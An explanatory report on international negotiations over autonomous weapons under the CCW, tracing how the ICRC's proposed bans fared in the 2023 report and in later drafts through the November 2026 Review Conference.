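According to Stop Killer Robots, 52 states made a joint statement supporting the draft at the May session, and others called it a minimum and asked for more. The draft provisionally listed 73 parties as participants, so its supporters were probably a clear majority. Majority support did not protect the text, because the talks required consensus. The broadest coalition at the session was also defending a draft that left out the ICRC's second ban.

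According to Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and civil society could no longer comment once delegations turned to the wording of the report. Russia repeatedly interrupted the European Union, which in the end could not speak either. After the formal meeting closed at 6 p.m. on Thursday, Damico invited a select group of states to a long informal meeting on the text. The informal talks continued through Friday.

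Stop Killer Robots describes these discussions as unrecorded, but UNOG has a log for a recording of nearly three hours from Friday morning. The log lists 29 states and no observers, though one microphone that was on for 17 seconds is unidentified. Russia spoke ten times, for about 18 minutes in total, longer than any other delegation. The log doesn't show who wanted which deletion, but it fits the campaigners' account that Russia played a large part in the drafting.

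Damico returned to a formal meeting at 5.50 that evening, ten minutes before the scheduled end, and then had to continue informally. He sent the observers out at that point, at Russia's request, although campaigners had sat in on informal discussions before. The remaining delegations negotiated until about one in the morning, when they adopted the report.

The ICRC was almost certainly outside the room when states settled the final text, because international organisations had to leave along with the campaigners. However, neither Stop Killer Robots nor Article 36 expressly names the ICRC among those who left, and the Russian request for what Stop Killer Robots calls "our exclusion" could conceivably have covered only the campaigners. The final text no longer required autonomous weapons to be predictable, explainable or traceable.

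## How did the adopted report fall short of what the ICRC asked?

The adopted report contained neither of the ICRC's two bans. The Chair's draft had at least included a rule against using autonomous weapons whose effects armies could not anticipate and control. In the final text, states agreed only that nobody should use weapons whose use would always be unlawful anyway.

### What delegations cut from the draft

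The French version of the report adopted by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), has four paragraphs of conclusions about the weapons themselves, compared with eleven in the United Nations text of the Chair's draft.

| Subject | Chair's draft, 6 May | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | No description, only advice that a future one should allow for new technology |
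| Prohibition | No deployment or use if effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires | No use if the weapons are "incapable of being used" in line with IHL (paragraph 21(b)) |
| Control | Human-machine interaction must be consistent with international law | Control is "needed" to comply with international law (paragraph 21(c)) |
| Ability to interrupt | Those responsible must be able to interrupt or disable the weapon, where feasible | Nothing |
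| Limits on targets, duration and area | Development and deployment "must include possible measures, where appropriate" | States "should" set limits, where necessary |
| Predictability | Measures to make the weapon sufficiently predictable, explainable and traceable, where appropriate | Nothing |
| Next mandate | Develop "a single set of measures" | Left to the parties' meeting in November 2023 |

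The ICRC lost more from the deletions, which included the draft's reference to self-destruct mechanisms, than from the change of "must" to "should". The draft's "must" applied only to "possible measures, where appropriate", so governments would have had plenty of discretion under either text.

Much of the argument took place in public before the talks moved behind closed doors, and Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, names the governments involved. China thought the description of the weapons was unclear, and Russia said the group had not discussed it enough. Russia also wanted to delete the draft's prohibition. Ecuador, Austria and Cuba tried to strengthen the prohibition by banning weapons that were not predictable, explainable and traceable, but the United States objected that existing IHL did not contain these terms.

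The United States and Britain made the same argument against the paragraph that would have listed predictability as a possible measure, although both had already adopted similar principles for their own armed forces. Austria and Mexico answered that the CCW was meant to continue codifying IHL, so states should not use IHL as a reason to refuse new requirements. The United States and Britain also said that IHL does not require anyone to be able to interrupt a weapon. Delegations eventually settled on the sentence about control in 21(c), without the word "human" before "control", which Austria regretted.

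The adopted report also reduced the draft's provisions on accountability to a reference to training operators. India had opposed a mechanism for investigating incidents, and Russia had said such matters were for each state to decide.

Both Russia and the United States stood in the way of the ICRC's first proposed ban. The ICRC was asking for new law, and the American objection would have kept out any requirement that went beyond existing IHL even if Russia had accepted the draft.

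### The ICRC's objections to paragraph 21(b)

In its statement after the May session, the ICRC concentrated on paragraph 21(b), under which autonomous weapons "must not be used if they are incapable of being used" lawfully. Perhaps its most important objection was that the paragraph gives no guidance on which types of weapon this covers. Even the American-led draft articles had given some guidance. According to a later US summary, they would have barred designers from making autonomous weapons that target civilians, that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or whose strikes would not be the responsibility of commanders and operators. The adopted report included none of these examples.

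Paragraph 21(b) also covers only use, so a government could develop, and even build or sell, a weapon that is unlawful by design without contradicting it. Protocol IV has a similar but narrower gap, since it does not cover production.

The ICRC also said that 21(b) arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not in others. For example, a weapon that attacks trucks might be lawful to use against a convoy in an empty desert but unlawful to use on a road full of refugees. Because the weapon can be used lawfully, 21(b) would not prohibit it in either place, and only the general rules of IHL would forbid using it on the road.

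Paragraph 23 of the adopted report partly makes up for these two gaps. It repeats the existing duty to determine, while studying or developing a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", the ICRC's usual phrase. A conscientious government would discover the problem with the truck-hunting weapon at that stage. But each government carries out its own review, and the report only encourages governments to share good practices.

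The report twice recognises that ethical considerations should guide the group's future work, but paragraph 21(b) refers only to IHL. The ICRC objected that this leaves out the public's concerns about autonomous weapons, especially those that target people. A ban based on IHL alone cannot resolve the ICRC's ethical objection, which also applies to lawful killings.

The ICRC concluded that paragraph 21(b) "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", and Boulanin calls it "rather tautological". However, it does set a very high threshold. Its wording is close to Russia's argument in March for banning only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, so a government that wanted to resist a specific ban could cite the paragraph.

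### How three munitions would fare

Three imaginary munitions that circle over a battlefield and choose their own targets help show the differences between the texts. The first strikes anything that matches the shape and heat of a tank. The second strikes anything that matches a human body. The third also targets tanks, but it uses sensor data to change its criteria for identifying them during flight. In this example, the army has tested the first two thoroughly and they behave as it expects.

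Under the ICRC's proposal, the army could use the munition that hunts tanks, because a tank is a military objective by nature. It would have to keep the munition away from civilians and limit how long it operates, over what area, and how many times it strikes. The army could not have the munition that hunts people, however reliable it was. The ICRC's *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) suggests treaty language that would ban developing, stockpiling or using any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The suggested language would also ban the munition that learns in flight, because its user cannot know in advance what will trigger it.

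The Chair's draft would have allowed the tank-hunter too, with looser limits. It would also have allowed the people-hunter if the commander could anticipate and control its effects. IHL would still have forbidden attacks on surrendering or wounded soldiers, but the draft had no separate rule against the weapon. The learning munition would probably have failed the draft's test for deployment and use. The army could still have developed it, and might have argued that trials showed that its behaviour changed only within narrow bounds.

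Paragraph 21(b) clearly permits the tank-hunter and does not clearly prohibit either of the others. To defend the people-hunter, the army would need to describe only one lawful use, and even the ICRC does not rule out that one exists. The army might describe an attack on a trench with no civilians nearby and no defender yet wounded or surrendering. For the learning munition, it might describe a desert where every vehicle belonged to the enemy. The ICRC would reply that a weapon with unpredictable triggers is indiscriminate by nature, so 21(b) already prohibits it. Both sides could cite the paragraph, because it gives no test for deciding whether a weapon is "incapable" of lawful use.

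### What the ICRC could still use

The ICRC said that the group's report set out a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations which could form the basis for new rules. It welcomed the recognition that IHL applies fully to the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use, and called the limits on targets, duration, area and scale "important". In its view, users must already apply such limits to comply with IHL, and armed forces generally do. It wanted states to make the limits more specific, above all by restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

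Stop Killer Robots viewed the same limits much less favourably, arguing that they might weaken existing law because states could decide for themselves whether any limit was necessary. This seems unlikely as a matter of law. The paragraph on these limits begins with the requirement that states meet their obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle, and a non-binding report cannot release them from IHL. The political risk is more plausible, since a government that set no limits could say it had found none necessary.

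Paragraph 21(c), on the need for control, was the most useful to the ICRC. In its March 2024 submission, the ICRC quoted it to support a guiding principle for any treaty, that people must control the use of force and its effects. The ICRC accepted that this did not always require direct control of the weapon. A commander might control the effects by choosing a predictable weapon and restricting where and for how long it operates.

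The United States, responding to the same UN request for views, quoted the same sentence but drew a different conclusion: "This control can be effectuated through software and autonomous functions". It pointed to defensive systems that hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It also cited an air force system that takes over an aircraft to keep it from flying into the ground, then returns control to the pilot. In its view, taking control away from an operator can sometimes carry out human intentions better.

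Omitting the word "human" allowed both interpretations. They overlap because the ICRC also accepts that software can carry out an attack within limits that a person has set. But the agreement in 21(c) does not cover what those limits should be, or whether a machine may ever select a person as its target.

### The campaigners' harsher verdicts

Article 36 agreed with the ICRC that 21(b) was circular, and thought the paragraph made "a mockery" of British, French and German claims that the CCW was the right place to deal with autonomous weapons. It dismissed the limits on targets, duration and area as "weakly formulated scraps". It suspected that Russia and the United States had allowed them only "to keep other states on the hook", since a complete failure would have made talks elsewhere more likely.

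In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2023) concluded that states were "no closer" to prohibiting or restricting these weapons. Acheson pointed out that the report suggests limiting types of target without mentioning the widely supported call to ban weapons that target people. Acheson also complained that the report does not require states to refrain from developing or using weapons that their own reviews find unlawful. This complaint is fair about development but overstated about use, because paragraph 21(b) and IHL both forbid using a weapon that can never comply with the law.

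The ICRC and the campaigners differed less over the text than over what states should do next. Article 36 wanted states to turn to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and Acheson called it reckless to stay in the CCW for endless discussions. The ICRC urged states to launch treaty negotiations but did not say where. It may have left this open deliberately, as it wanted to remain useful to governments on both sides of the argument over where to negotiate.

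Events that autumn gave some support to Article 36's suspicion. On 1 November 2023, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Boulanin writes that the United States, Britain and France supported it on condition that it named the CCW group as the main forum. These votes suggest that several military powers wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, but do not prove that those powers accepted the limits in May for that reason.

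Acheson had also predicted that the November meeting of the CCW parties would give the group only ten days and much the same mandate. The group did get only ten days a year, but its mandate changed. According to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023), the group was now to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", preferably before the end of 2025. An "instrument" was a more definite goal than "possible measures", while "without prejudging its nature" reassured governments that did not want a treaty.

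### The two bans from 2024 to November 2026

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a working draft, restored much of what the first ban had lost in May 2023. It again asked states to ensure that users could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This provision would have covered the munition that learns in flight if its learning changed what it searched for.

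By July 2026 the group had a draft of its final report. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published that August, paragraph 32 of the draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if users could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as IHL requires. Paragraph 39(c) restored references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which delegations had removed in 2023. The ICRC urged states to keep both provisions. But paragraph 32, like the Chair's 2023 draft, tied its standard to existing law and so did not specify how much uncertainty it allowed.

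There had been no comparable progress on the ban on targeting people, and the July draft did not include it. Earlier versions had also restricted targets to military objectives by nature, but the July draft did not. To show why that restriction mattered, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a journey. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in civilian use by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

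The ICRC asked states to restore the restriction and to insert a new paragraph, 35 bis, prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons that people trigger or whose target profile represents people. It added to its earlier arguments a warning that anti-personnel weapons could spread beyond the battlefield. Police forces might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

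Even so, the ICRC called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for starting treaty negotiations, even without either addition. It would accept talks starting before states had agreed to its second ban, as long as any eventual treaty included that ban. It wanted the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due that November, to authorise negotiations in 2027.

In the early hours of 21 November 2026, the parties agreed only to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, quoted in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thoni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says Russia was the country that refused "negotiate", and quotes the mandate as "elaborate,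 by consensus, an instrument". According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

Thoni told AFP that the process should work out which weapons states can forbid under IHL and which they can only regulate. The ICRC's first proposed ban fits that task fairly well because it mostly restates IHL, but its proposed ban on targeting people does not fit. Any state that considers existing law sufficient can still block the ban on targeting people.
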